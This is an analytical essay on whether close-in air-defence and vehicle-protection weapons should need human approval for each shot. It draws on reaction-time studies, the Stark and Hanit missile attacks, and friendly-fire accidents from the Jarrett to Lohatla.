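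Crews who aim by hand have lost more time than the drones' higher speed alone would explain. UNN's *Russian jet-powered UAVs are making Ukraine's mobile air defense teams ineffective* (2026), relaying a report in The Times, puts the time mobile gun teams have to respond at about 60 seconds for an older drone and about six for a jet. If speed were the only factor, a jet three times as fast would leave them 20 seconds. Fixed delays could account for the difference. If a propeller drone takes 81 seconds from first warning to the firing point, and the crew always loses 21 of them passing on the warning and swinging the gun round, 60 seconds remain. A jet covers the same distance in 27 seconds, which leaves six after the same delay. The 21-second delay is hypothetical, and the jets' greater height probably matters too, but the example shows why saving a few seconds on aiming helps far more against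 a fast target.

### How long a person needs

The operator has to notice the target, work out what it is and press a button. Laboratory times for such tasks range from under a second to 15 seconds, mostly because what counts as identifying the target varies widely.

*Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception* (2023) reports that people in pilot work took about 0.7 seconds on average to make a simple classification. The experimenters used this average to set their time limits, treating two seconds as no time pressure, 750 milliseconds as moderate pressure and 500 milliseconds as intense pressure. The half second that P. W. Singer allows for overriding a land-based Phalanx would count as intense pressure even for this simple task.

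Judging a machine's suggestion takes longer. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, a 2025 study of how drivers respond to suggestions from an automated car, found that they needed no more than 3.5 seconds on average to decide. The experimenters then repeated the test with limits of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, reasoning that most real decisions are urgent. The task resembles approval mode, but drivers know what roads look like and what usually happens on them, and few people know radar contacts that well.

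The experiment closest to a weapon operator's task is in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025). Volunteers classified dots on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. Clicking on a dot showed its speed, altitude, origin, weapons, reply to an identification signal and other details. The volunteers then worked through a decision tree, a series of questions with set thresholds, and pressed one of two buttons. In preliminary trials, this took an average of 9 to 15 seconds per target. Even a person who followed the tree perfectly would have recognised only 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly labelled 4.6 per cent of the others as hostile.

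The participants were paid members of the public with a median age of about 26, and the main measurements came from 18 of the 28 people in the first experiment. Kaza and colleagues discarded the other ten because they had completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks, so the remaining data are skewed towards quicker people. Trained operators would probably be faster still, because they would know the display by heart and could skip questions whose answers were already clear from the situation.

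However, everyone in these experiments was waiting for the next task. A sailor several hours into a quiet watch first has to notice that something has happened, and may want to ask a colleague. None of the three studies timed a trained crew at a weapon. The case of the American bomb over Serbia gives a rough combat figure of about nine seconds between the crew seeing the likely church steeple and steering away. Machines and crews can be quicker when they have less to question. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, gives six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, a British air defence missile, but gives no separate figure for the human decision.

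### Where speed rules out approval

In clear weather, an operator has time to approve firing at a propeller drone. Even if the operator takes 15 seconds to classify it, as long as the averages in the radar experiment, the turret still has more than 20 seconds to shoot. In fog there are nine seconds, which is enough to judge a recommendation and fire but not to go through a long list of questions. The speed of these drones is therefore not a good reason to let turrets fire at them without approval, though a force may have other good reasons, such as a shortage of operators.

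Jet drones leave less time. At 2 kilometres, a decision that takes 3.5 seconds leaves over eight seconds for aiming and shooting, but one that takes 12 seconds leaves none. At the air force's range of about one kilometre, the quicker decision leaves 2.5 seconds, in which a heavy machine gun firing 800 rounds a minute can fire about 33 rounds. In fog, the drone arrives before the average driver in the car study would have decided.

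Yet the Kyiv turrets have shot down jet drones, and the company says a person approves the shots. Inshe.tv reports that the turret aims itself and an operator tens of kilometres away then confirms with one press of a button. Accounts of the operator's role differ, however, as Ihnat speaks of turrets that "eliminate the human factor". If the company is right, a person can approve shots at this speed, probably because the operator has little to identify. Ukraine closed its skies to civil flights in 2022, so during an air raid a fast object coming from the direction the radar indicated is very likely to be Russian. An operator near a working airport would need to check much more.

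The Phalanx figures leave 15 seconds for a subsonic missile, which is just enough for the full radar classification but not for a question to the bridge as well. A supersonic missile leaves 3.5 seconds at best. A sailor already looking at the panel could press the button in that time, but could hardly check the recommendation first. As targets get faster, operators lose the time to check well before they lose the time to press the button. This supports Bode and Watts's complaint that approval at machine speed can be approval in name only. It also explains why SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally work in veto mode, though the institute warns that public information about the rules is scarce.

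When an operator runs out of time to decide, the weapon's mode determines whether it fires. A sailor who needs five seconds and has three will let a missile through in approval mode, or let the gun fire at a friendly aircraft in veto mode. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) makes this explicit in a mathematical model of how much a person contributes to such decisions.

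### Vehicle protection systems

The case against having a person approve each shot is strongest for systems that protect tanks. Anti-tank weapons typically approach at 100 to 400 metres a second, according to Military Machine, a website on military equipment. A grenade fired from 50 metres away therefore arrives in 0.125 to 0.5 seconds, which is less time than even the simple laboratory classification took.

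SIPRI found 17 models of vehicle protection system that physically destroy the incoming round, all designed to detect, track and select targets without human help. According to its survey, this is because there is far too little time for anyone to authorise or supervise the shot. SIPRI gives a reaction time of less than a millisecond for one German system made by Rheinmetall. It also cites an estimate that a system reacting in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile came from at least 400 metres away. That estimate must include more than the reaction time, since even a missile travelling at 400 metres a second covers only 120 metres in 300 milliseconds.

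Israel's Trophy system can show a tank's crew what is coming and from where, but it can fire without them, according to SlashGear's *Tank Trophy System Explained*. Leonardo DRS, its American supplier, says in *TROPHY* that the system engages only threats that endanger the vehicle. The computer can test this from the path of the incoming round, but the path doesn't indicate whether friendly soldiers are standing next to the tank, so the crew still has to account for them. SIPRI says people inside a vehicle can override or shut down its protection system. They can do this before entering a crowded street, but they won't have time once someone has fired a grenade.

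At the speeds given above, a guided missile launched at a tank from 2 kilometres away takes between five and 20 seconds to arrive. In principle, a crew could approve an interception in that time if the sensors detected the launch at once. But the crew cannot know in advance whether the next attack will be a missile from a distant hill or a grenade from a window, and a system that waited for approval would fail to stop the grenade.

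### Earlier warning and outer defences

Detecting a target one kilometre further out adds about 18 seconds of warning against a propeller drone, six against a jet drone, 3.3 against a subsonic missile and 1.2 against a missile at 850 metres a second. Making time for human approval therefore takes much less extra detection range against drones than against fast missiles. If an operator needs 12 seconds to classify a target and the weapon needs another three, a turret that must start firing at one kilometre needs a firm track of a jet drone at about 3.5 kilometres. With the same timings, a Phalanx firing at 3,600 metres needs to track the 850-metre-a-second missile from about 16 kilometres, well beyond the 9,100 metres at which it ranks threats automatically.

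Other sensors can provide some of that distance. For example, the radar feed to a Sky Sentinel lets the operator start considering a drone before it appears on the turret's camera. On ships, a Phalanx operator can also start earlier if the weapon is connected to the main combat system.

However, a warning only helps if the crew has a weapon that can respond. *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*, an Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, describes an air defence crew near Kyiv whose commander, Volodymyr Serdiuk, watches his sector on a tablet fed by a central radar system. A red marker appears, someone shouts, and moments later the jet drone has passed overhead. The crew's heavy machine guns can't match its speed or height, so more time to decide would not have helped them much. A longer warning also doesn't help a ship whose gun is in stand-by, as the *Stark*'s was.

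Longer-range weapons reduce a ship's reliance on its close-in gun, but their operators have to decide earlier. The ship-launched Sea Sparrow missile works best at 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres and takes six to 25 seconds to fly that far, according to the National Academies. To meet a subsonic missile 6.5 kilometres away, the ship must launch while the target is still about 14 kilometres out, or nearly 28 kilometres out if the target flies at 850 metres a second. Even this outer layer had already moved to veto mode, with fire control that the Academies' report describes as "manned only to intervene in automatic process".

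Someone has usually identified a target by the time it gets close to the gun. If the crew has already fired two missiles at a contact, the sailor at the Phalanx panel doesn't need to work out whether it is hostile. SeaRAM, a related system that fires missiles, adds a layer between those missiles and the gun. As Defense Industry Daily notes, it saves seconds by launching on a flat path instead of straight up.

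Outer layers of defense can also fail when the enemy changes weapons. Until recently, interceptor drones brought down most of Russia's propeller drones, but The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* says most interceptors are too slow to catch the jets. The turrets then face more targets, with less time for each and probably less help from the outer layers.

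### Approving a whole raid or sector

A commander can also decide on a group of targets at once. If radar detects several jet drones 30 kilometres from a city, they will arrive in about three minutes. The commander could use that time to check their origin, look for friendly aircraft nearby and authorise the turrets to fire at that group. Each turret would then shoot without further approval. UA.News reports that Russia sends jet drones towards various regions in small groups, which suits group approval better than a continuous stream from every direction would.

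Approval by sector covers a piece of sky instead of a list of contacts. The officer might allow fire at anything approaching from the north-east above a certain speed for the next ten minutes. Ukraine's defenders already use jamming and AI to steer drones into narrow corridors, according to the Associated Press report. Those corridors would make such a sector easier to define, although the jets are making the steering harder.

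Existing practice comes close to both ideas. SIPRI describes how crews update air defence systems during operations with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, creating zones where it is safe to fire. It also reports that Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, has a fully automatic mode that crews reserve for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. People have decided beforehand that these missiles are dangerous and recognisable enough for the system to act without waiting for a human decision.

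Whether this still counts as human approval depends mainly on how much the approver knows about the targets and how long the permission lasts. An officer who authorises fire at six contacts on the screen for the next five minutes has judged those six contacts, while one who opens a sector until dawn has judged only a type of target. Unless someone stays at the hold-fire switch, the second officer has in effect put the turrets in preset mode. The broader permission can also endanger friendly aircraft. In Kyiv's defences, Ukrainian F-16s chase the jet drones through the same sky, so an order to fire at anything fast would cover the F-16s too.

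## Attacks that got through while the weapon was off or waiting

A missile can get past a close-in weapon because a person takes too long to approve the shot, or because someone left the weapon off before the attack began. In both cases, human control has reduced the ship's protection. But the weapon may also be faulty, blocked by the ship's own structure or unable to detect the target, in which case it would have failed even without human supervision. Real attacks are hard to sort into these two groups because a gun that never fired leaves little evidence of whether it would have hit.

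Crews usually had more time to react than the calculations for fast missiles would suggest. The crew of the *Stark*, which lost 37 sailors, had several minutes.

### Nineteen minutes aboard the *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the *Stark* was patrolling the central Persian Gulf, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack shipping. An American radar aircraft had been reporting one of them since about 20:00, and at 20:15 Captain Brindel told his tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely.

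The times in the table come from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the U.S. Navy inquiry and reconstructed what followed from testimony and recorded radio traffic. The detection range comes from an account of the attack published by the U.S. Naval Institute, and the launch ranges come from *The Tanker War Part 2* (2025), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing.

| Local time | Iraqi jet and missiles | Aboard the *Stark* |
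|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Flying south-east over the Gulf | The Phalanx operator leaves his post to go to the toilet |
| 20:58 | The ship's radar detects the jet about 130 km away | Brindel goes to his cabin |
| 21:03 | 80 km away | A sailor asks to radio a warning and Moncrief tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship, 60 km away | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile from about 41 km | A lookout reports a bright light; Moncrief sees the turn and sends for Brindel |
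| 21:08 | Fires the second missile from about 28 km | The crew sends two radio warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | A fire-control radar locks on to the jet |

Sharp found that the Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack and could not fire. According to the Naval Institute's account, however, the gun was off until Moncrief ordered stand-by at about 21:08. Naval Gazing describes stand-by as a warm-up in which the computers start and run their tests and the hydraulics get ready. If the Naval Institute's account is right, the gun had about a minute to prepare. Sharp's finding is the stronger evidence, because he held formal hearings and specifically examined the gun's status, but the gun could not have fired in either version.

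Several people could have changed that. The absent operator had permission from the senior fire-control technician to be away, but neither of them told Moncrief. At 21:04 the technician sent someone to fetch the operator, but the post was still empty when the missiles hit. The inquiry names Moncrief and the technician as people who did not put the gun into manual mode.

The second-in-command, who could have taken over, walked into the combat information centre at about 21:04 to discuss administrative business, saw that Moncrief was busy and waited without asking what was going on. When Moncrief ordered an officer to take the weapons control console, the second-in-command was sitting at it and had to get up.

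Brindel had known since about 20:45 that an Iraqi military aircraft was some 220 kilometres away and flying the usual profile for an attack on a ship, but nobody told him when his ship's radar picked it up. He also thought he had set a higher level of readiness than the one Moncrief and the weapons control officer were working to.

The crew had eleven minutes from first detecting the jet, four from its turn towards the ship, and about two from the first launch. That was long enough for someone to reach the panel and change the weapon's mode. But the watch expected the jet to fly past, and was preparing to collect data for a routine report about it. The weapon's mode stayed unchanged because the watch was slow to recognise the threat, not because approval to fire was slow. Nobody had yet begun deciding whether to shoot.

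The *Stark* had one operator per weapon, but this gave no protection once the operator had left the room. A navy that requires approval for each shot needs both an assigned operator and a backup who is ready to take over the panel.

### Whether automatic mode would have saved the ship

The missiles approached from 30 degrees to the left of the bow. On frigates of this class, the Phalanx is near the stern, on top of the helicopter hangar, and the rest of the ship blocks part of its forward view. According to the Naval Institute's account, the missiles were near the limit of the arc in which the gun could engage and may have flown in along the edge of its blind zone.

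The *Stark* had been running at full power on a course of 300 degrees since 20:24 and held that course until the missiles hit. Nobody ordered the 60-degree right turn that would have put the missiles squarely on the ship's left side, where the gun had a clear view.

Sharp reported that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have met the danger without the ship taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. He was judging all the ship's weapons, including those that could have threatened the jet before it fired. An unnamed source spoke specifically about the Phalanx, telling the newspaper days after the attack, "If they had flipped the switch to automatic, it would have worked."

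The gap between the missiles would have given the gun time to deal with the first before the second came into range. An Exocet, the French missile that Iraq used, flies at about 600 miles an hour, or 270 metres a second, so it would cross the last 3,600 metres in about 13 seconds. According to the Naval Institute's account, the Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if someone had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside. Stopping even one would probably have saved lives, though the sources disagree about which did more harm. The Naval Institute's account attributes the casualties to the second missile, while Sharp found that the first did more damage, despite failing to explode, because it carried burning fuel deeper into the ship.

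There are good reasons to doubt that the gun would have hit its target. The House Armed Services Committee concluded that the crew could have made a hit on the ship less likely but could not have ruled one out, according to news reports collected in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012). A sister ship had also done badly in an exercise off Puerto Rico, in which drones stood in for Exocets. The Los Angeles Times' *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test* cites unnamed officials who said that this ship failed several times to detect and defend fully against the drones. One of them said that the Phalanx radar was the only radar aboard that failed to detect them. The Naval Institute describes what appears to be the same exercise, which it dates to three days before the attack, but reports that the Navy rated the defences "adequate", though the ships sometimes lost track of an incoming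 missile.

The *Stark*'s gun also had an intermittent test fault, and the crew had not fired it for eight weeks. Some of the crew wrongly believed they could fire it for training or calibration only in an area approved for gunnery.

Automatic mode might have achieved very little if the *Stark* had stayed on her heading. Turning the ship as well would have given her a much better chance, but a Phalanx cannot do that. Somebody had to recognise the threat and order the turn, and anyone who had done so in time could also have switched on the gun. The attack is therefore strong evidence that leaving a weapon off is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that taking people out of the decision would have saved the 37 sailors who died.

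### The rules, the blame and the changes

The *Stark*'s rules of engagement, which set out when a commander may use force, gave commanders the right and the responsibility to protect their ships. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They also required a series of steps against an unidentified aircraft, beginning with a radio request for its identity and intentions. The *Stark* sent that request about a minute after the first launch and did not use the prescribed wording.

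Three days earlier, another American ship, the destroyer *Coontz*, had responded differently to a similar approach. When an Iraqi jet came within 39 miles, according to the Naval Institute's account, her crew asked it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, they took precautions that didn't commit them to firing. They turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards them.

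Brindel described strong pressure not to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told reporters that the rules treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly and that he could fire only if they showed hostile intent. In a 1988 interview that Time reprints, he said that an American warship had come close to shooting down an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims, probably in 1985, and that senior officials had drilled the story into every captain in the Gulf. The Navy could not immediately confirm the incident. The story is a plausible reason to hesitate before firing at a jet, but a poor reason to leave the Phalanx in stand-by rather than manual.

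The Navy blamed the officers more than the equipment. Sharp accused Brindel of "laxness", and the Naval Institute quotes his finding that the team's readiness against air attack "had disintegrated". A review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. The commander of the Atlantic Fleet reprimanded them instead, and both left the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The commander's reasons included their bravery in saving the ship and the unexpected source of the attack.

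Accounts of the rule changes conflict. Sharp's report, dated 12 June, records that the Navy had already modified the rules of engagement. A later article from the U.S. Naval Institute says that the attack led directly to the revision, which made it clearer that captains could act on hostile intent. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, says that the rules officially stayed the same and that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior U.S. military officer, visited the Gulf to urge captains to interpret "hostile intent" more broadly. Sharp's report is the better source on whether the text changed. The Press' *Frigate's weapons turned off?* (1987) reported within days of the attack that ships remained in Condition 3, with about a third of the crew at battle stations, but had orders to defend themselves more aggressively.

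Much of the publicly known response aimed to help ships survive a hit. Congress provided $64 million for emergency equipment, and the fleet received three times as many breathing sets for firefighters, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1988). Any new instructions on Phalanx modes are harder to trace, because the Navy blacked out the opinions and most of the recommendations in the inquiry report it released.

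The greater readiness to shoot was also dangerous. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Brindel thought the *Stark*'s fate had probably influenced the *Vincennes*'s captain.

### The *Hanit*, the *Moskva* and the *Gravely*

The Israeli corvette *Hanit* is the closest parallel to the *Stark*. On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah hit her off the Lebanese coast with an anti-ship missile, killing four sailors. She carried a Phalanx and short-range defensive missiles, but the crew had not activated them because they did not expect Hezbollah to have such a missile. According to Israeli press accounts of the military inquiry, some intelligence officers had considered the possibility, but the crew went to sea without a warning they could act on.

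The *Hanit*'s officers could have activated her defences before the attack, so hers is a case of people leaving the weapon off. The mistake began well before the missile was launched, and possibly ashore. An extra operator at the panel would have helped only if that person had permission to use the gun and a reason to watch for missiles. Without a minute-by-minute account like Sharp's, we can't tell how long the crew had to respond or whether the Phalanx would have hit the missile.

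The Russian cruiser *Moskva*, which sank in the Black Sea in April 2022, is much harder to classify. Ukraine said it had hit the ship with two Neptune anti-ship missiles, while Russia blamed a fire that set off ammunition. The ship had six automatic 30-millimetre close-in guns, and it is unclear why they failed to stop the missiles. The crew may have left them off or reacted too late, or the guns may not have worked. Russia has not released a technical inquiry that would settle the matter, so the *Moskva* cannot fairly be counted as a loss caused by human control.

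On 30 January 2024, in the Red Sea, the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx close-in gun to shoot down a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The missile was about a mile from the ship. At that distance, a missile flying a little below the speed of sound would have been five or six seconds from impact. Press reports at the time named the gun but did not give its mode. A sailor could have approved the shot as the missile approached, or the gun could have fired by itself.

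The *Gravely* case therefore doesn't support either side in the argument over approval. Her crew had been working for weeks in waters where the Houthis were firing at ships, so they had good reason to keep the gun ready. The crews of the *Stark* and *Hanit* did not expect an attack. This difference in readiness is easier to establish than any difference in the modes their guns were in.

In Ukraine in 2026, the main problem has sometimes been a lack of suitable weapons, as it was for Serdiuk's machine-gun crew near Kyiv. Letting their guns fire without approval would not have helped against the jet drone that passed overhead.

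### Why captains leave automatic mode off

Brindel gave the most obvious reason, the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that a crew could program the Phalanx to look only for something moving at the speed of a rocket. That would exclude helicopters and slow aircraft, but it would do much less to protect a fighter jet, which can fly low at about the speed of an Exocet.

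People on deck are also at risk. The mount turns and fires so quickly that a sailor painting a railing beside it, or a crew preparing a helicopter, may have no warning. Manual mode prevents unexpected shots, but the mount still tracks targets and can move unexpectedly. A captain may therefore want the gun in stand-by while people work nearby.

On a long patrol, keeping the radar and drive running also adds wear to equipment that already breaks down often. But saving the gun for an emergency can leave its faults undiscovered, and it gives the crew less practice running and firing it.

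False alarms can lead operators to turn off even a system that only warns them. On the *Stark*, the sailor watching for enemy radar signals had switched off the audible missile alarm on his set because, he said afterwards, it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. The alarm might not have sounded that night anyway, because the set's stored description of the Exocet may have been wrong or out of date. A false alarm is more serious with a gun in automatic mode than with a warning system, because the gun may fire at whatever caused it.

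These are sensible reasons to avoid automatic mode for much of a patrol, but most of them do not justify leaving the gun in stand-by. A sailor at the panel in manual mode would have time to approve a shot at a missile as slow as an Exocet. In stand-by, the gun is no use until the crew has recognised the danger by some other means.

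## Automatic weapons that fired at the wrong target

Captains who keep a close-in gun out of automatic mode mostly fear that it will hit friendly forces. At least six accidents with such guns between 1983 and 2007 are publicly known, and they killed eleven people. Nine of them died in an accident with a South African gun that its crew had aimed by hand. In two of the six accidents, a gun locked on to the wrong object, and in one of those an officer gave the order to fire.

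The causes of these incidents matter for staffing because an operator can reject a wrong target but can do very little about a broken gear.

### Decoys mistaken for a missile

On 25 February 1991 the American battleship *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait, with the frigate *Jarrett* two to three miles off its port side. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun was in automatic mode. When the *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw missiles away from a ship, the gun fired a short burst at it. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* cites an estimate by the *Missouri*'s former executive officer that four rounds hit the battleship. The rounds had lost most of their energy by then. All but one bounced off, leaving dents, and the other went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

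The accounts disagree about whether there was a missile to shoot at. The Department of Defense says the burst came during the engagement in which a British destroyer, the *Gloucester*, shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two alarms, the first of them for the real missile, before dawn. In the afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left, another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a second missile. The *Missouri* launched chaff, and the *Jarrett*'s gun fired. If the afternoon timing is right, the gun fired during a false alarm. The War Zone's account is more detailed and follows video shot aboard the *Missouri*, whereas the Department of Defense was mainly tracing exposure to depleted uranium and gave the episode one paragraph.

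The cause is also unclear. The Department of Defense says the gun "malfunctioned", which could mean that some part failed, or that everything worked and the chaff passed the threat test. A cloud drifting on the wind should be too slow to pass, though chaff moves faster just after launch. The *Missouri*'s four Phalanxes did not fire during the morning alarm, although they were in automatic and the ship had also launched decoys, so chaff evidently doesn't always set the gun off.

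Approval mode would probably have prevented the accident. A sailor on the *Jarrett* would have seen a recommendation to fire towards a friendly battleship, which is a good reason to refuse if the sailor knew where the *Missouri* was and that it had just launched chaff. But the sailor would also have heard that a missile was coming, and the Phalanx of 1991 had no camera to check this.

A veto would have done less. Even at the slower of its two rates of fire, the Phalanx fires 35 rounds in the 0.7 seconds that laboratory volunteers needed for the simplest classification. The rounds took about three seconds or more to reach the *Missouri*. A short burst would have ended by then, so a sailor who waited to see where the rounds landed could have prevented only a second burst.

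### An order to fire that came too early

The Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft on 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The A-6 was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew were supposed to identify the aircraft, then find and shoot at the target behind it. The target reflected radar well to make it easier to lock on to, but the gun tracked the aircraft. Its shells set the engines on fire and knocked out the hydraulics, and both airmen ejected with minor injuries.

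Early reports blamed a mechanical failure in the Phalanx. Investigators later concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered it to fire while the A-6 was still within the area the gun could cover, so a person approved this shot. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* adds that the gun was in manual mode. The article mistakenly includes the chaff from the *Missouri* accident in its account of this one, but manual operation is consistent with the officer's order to fire.

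The seriousness of the officer's mistake depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two governments stated very differently. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese defence official said 100 metres. The A-6 was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres a second. If it flew straight over the ship, it would have left the gun's listed effective range of 1,490 metres about 8.5 seconds later. With the long cable, the target would have entered that range about 14 seconds after the aircraft passed overhead and stayed in it until about 31 seconds, so the officer only needed to wait. With the short cable, the target would have followed just over half a second behind the aircraft, and waiting would not have separated them. The finding that he fired too early makes more sense with the American figure. If the Japanese figure is correct, much of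 the blame belongs to whoever planned the exercise.

Conditions were nearly ideal for human judgement. The sky was clear, the aircraft was slower than most anti-ship missiles, and everyone knew that friendly airmen were in front of the gun. However, the exercise measured how quickly the ship responded, which gave the crew a reason to hurry. It is not clear that a dedicated operator would have helped, because someone was already controlling the gun and the order came from a superior. A second person might have helped if their only job was to confirm that the aircraft was clear and they had the authority to stop the shot. The camera on later versions of the Phalanx might also have helped, because it points where the gun points and would have shown an aircraft instead of a towed target.

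### Shells and wreckage that kept going

On 13 October 1989 the American cargo ship *El Paso* was practising with her Phalanx against a drone off the US East Coast. The gun hit the drone, then treated the falling wreck as a continuing threat and fired again. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

The gun engaged the right target both times, but its computer did not register that the drone was no longer a threat, and there was a ship beyond it. Shells from a Phalanx can fly about 5,500 metres, nearly four times the gun's effective range, and the naval rounds don't self-destruct in the air as the land version's do. Brief accounts of the accident don't state which mode the gun was in, but they describe it as starting the second engagement by itself, which suggests automatic mode.

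This is the accident that a supervisor with a hold-fire switch had the best chance of stopping. A drone that falls freely from 100 metres takes 4.5 seconds to reach the water. Someone watching it through binoculars or on a screen, already expecting a hit, could have given the order to stop firing in that time. A fall from 20 metres takes only two seconds, so the chance is much smaller. The brief accounts do not give the drone's height either.

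Stopping early is also dangerous, because wreckage can still hit the ship. On 10 February 1983, in a similar exercise, the frigate *Antrim* shot down a drone at close range with its Phalanx. The wreckage bounced off the water and hit the ship, where leftover fuel started a fire and a civilian instructor died. A crew that had seen this would want the gun to keep firing at anything still heading their way, but the same behaviour killed the officer on the *Iwo Jima*. No mode of control would have saved the instructor once the drone was that close, since the shot itself was correct.

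### The broken gun at Lohatla

The worst of the six accidents happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, an army training ground in South Africa. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns, each with a crew of four, stood in a row 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The defence minister told parliament that the guns were set to manual (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). In manual mode, the crew aim the barrels and clamp them in position. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within limits that a computer enforces.

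The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. Lekota described this as normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring fifteen.

Reports of the burst vary widely. Lekota's written statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as saying one-eighth of a second, which can't be right, because a single barrel would then have fired faster than all six barrels of a Phalanx. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells, until its two 250-round magazines were empty. Lekota's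 figure of 137 rounds for each magazine contradicts this. The later accounts agree that the burst was over within about two seconds.

Many people first suspected the computer. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, a blog post, raised the possibility of a software glitch, although the army spokesman it quoted assumed a mechanical problem. The strongest case for a computer fault came from Richard Young, the head of a defence company that had worked on upgrades for South Africa's air defence guns. He told ITWeb that he had seen one of the guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to keep the gun from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down. Young also said he had heard that the manufacturer warned against fully automating the gun.

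Jim O'Halloran, a specialist at the defence publisher Jane's, disagreed within a week. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suggested that a jammed shell had gone off and set the turret spinning, and called the accident "not a robot gone out of control".

The army's board of inquiry found a different mechanical cause. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, and according to Lekota the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board wanted the guns redesigned and tested again before the army accepted them back. In a later article about the army buying spares for the same guns, Army Technology called the problem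 a design flaw.

The evidence for the mechanical explanation is much stronger. Investigators could see and count similar damage on other guns, and a fault in the aiming software is a poor explanation for a gun whose barrels were supposed to be clamped. The main weakness is that the army investigated itself. Its report was finished but still unpublished in mid-January 2008, and an opposition party was demanding its release, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The soldiers' union had already asked for independent ballistics experts to certify the guns, as Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported. After the board had reported, Young still saw negligence because he believed that stops limiting the gun's swing were missing, a criticism that doesn't depend on a software fault.

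More operators would not have helped. The gun had four crew, a safety officer was in charge of the exercise, and technicians had just been working on the gun. Hosken and colleagues describe an officer who risked her life trying to stop it and could not. It hit the crews standing at the other guns, so a weapon run from a shelter would have put fewer people in danger, whatever its mode.

The remaining accident also began with maintenance, but it was harmless. On 5 May 1994, a Phalanx on the cruiser *Lake Erie*, moored at Pearl Harbor, fired two rounds while sailors were testing its firing circuit. A Navy investigation found that the sailors had not done the required inspections properly and had missed two rounds left in the ammunition feed. The Navy believes the rounds landed on an empty mountainside.

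### Which shots a person could have stopped

| Accident | Mode | Cause | Harm | Could a person have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antrim*, 1983 | Not stated | Wreckage from a correct shot | One dead | No |
| *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima*, 1989 | Probably automatic | Gun fired again at a falling drone, with a ship beyond it | One dead, one injured | Possibly, between bursts |
| *Jarrett* and *Missouri*, 1991 | Automatic | Gun fired at chaff | Slight damage | Probably, by refusing approval |
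| *Lake Erie*, 1994 | Maintenance test | Rounds left in the gun | None | Only by inspecting it properly |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | Manual | Gun tracked the towing aircraft, and an officer ordered fire too early | Aircraft lost, two minor injuries | Yes, by waiting |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Manual | Broken part in the turning gear | Nine dead, 15 injured | No |

A supervisor watching only one gun might have prevented the burst at the *Missouri* and the death on the *Iwo Jima*. These are also the two accidents in which the gun was, or probably was, in automatic, which is some support for keeping a person involved. But preventing them did not require one person for each gun. The useful information on the *El Paso* was that the drone was falling with another ship behind it, and on the *Jarrett* that the *Missouri* had just launched chaff. Somebody with a view of the whole area was better placed to know these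 things than somebody watching a single radar contact.

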